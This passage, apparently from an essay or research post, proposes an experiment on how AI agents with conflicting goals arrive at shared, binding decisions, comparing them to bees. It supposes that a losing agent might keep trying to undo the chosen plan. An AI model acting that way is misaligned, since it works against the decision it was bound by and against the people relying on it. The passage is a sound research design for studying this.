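A better test for undesigned arbitration would start from a conflict like that one and add what makes the bees' decision binding. The agents would need different goals, an outcome they all had to share, and a platform that didn't simply reward the fastest agent. As in the test with the security reviewer and the deadline, the experimenter could vary how much each agent had at stake and see whether agents with more to lose won more often. The experimenter would also need to check whether the losing agent then helped with the chosen plan or kept trying to undo it. Repeating the experiment with models that had never trained alongside other agents would indicate how much of the result came from that training. Replacing the members one at a time would test whether the way of settling disputes belonged to the group.
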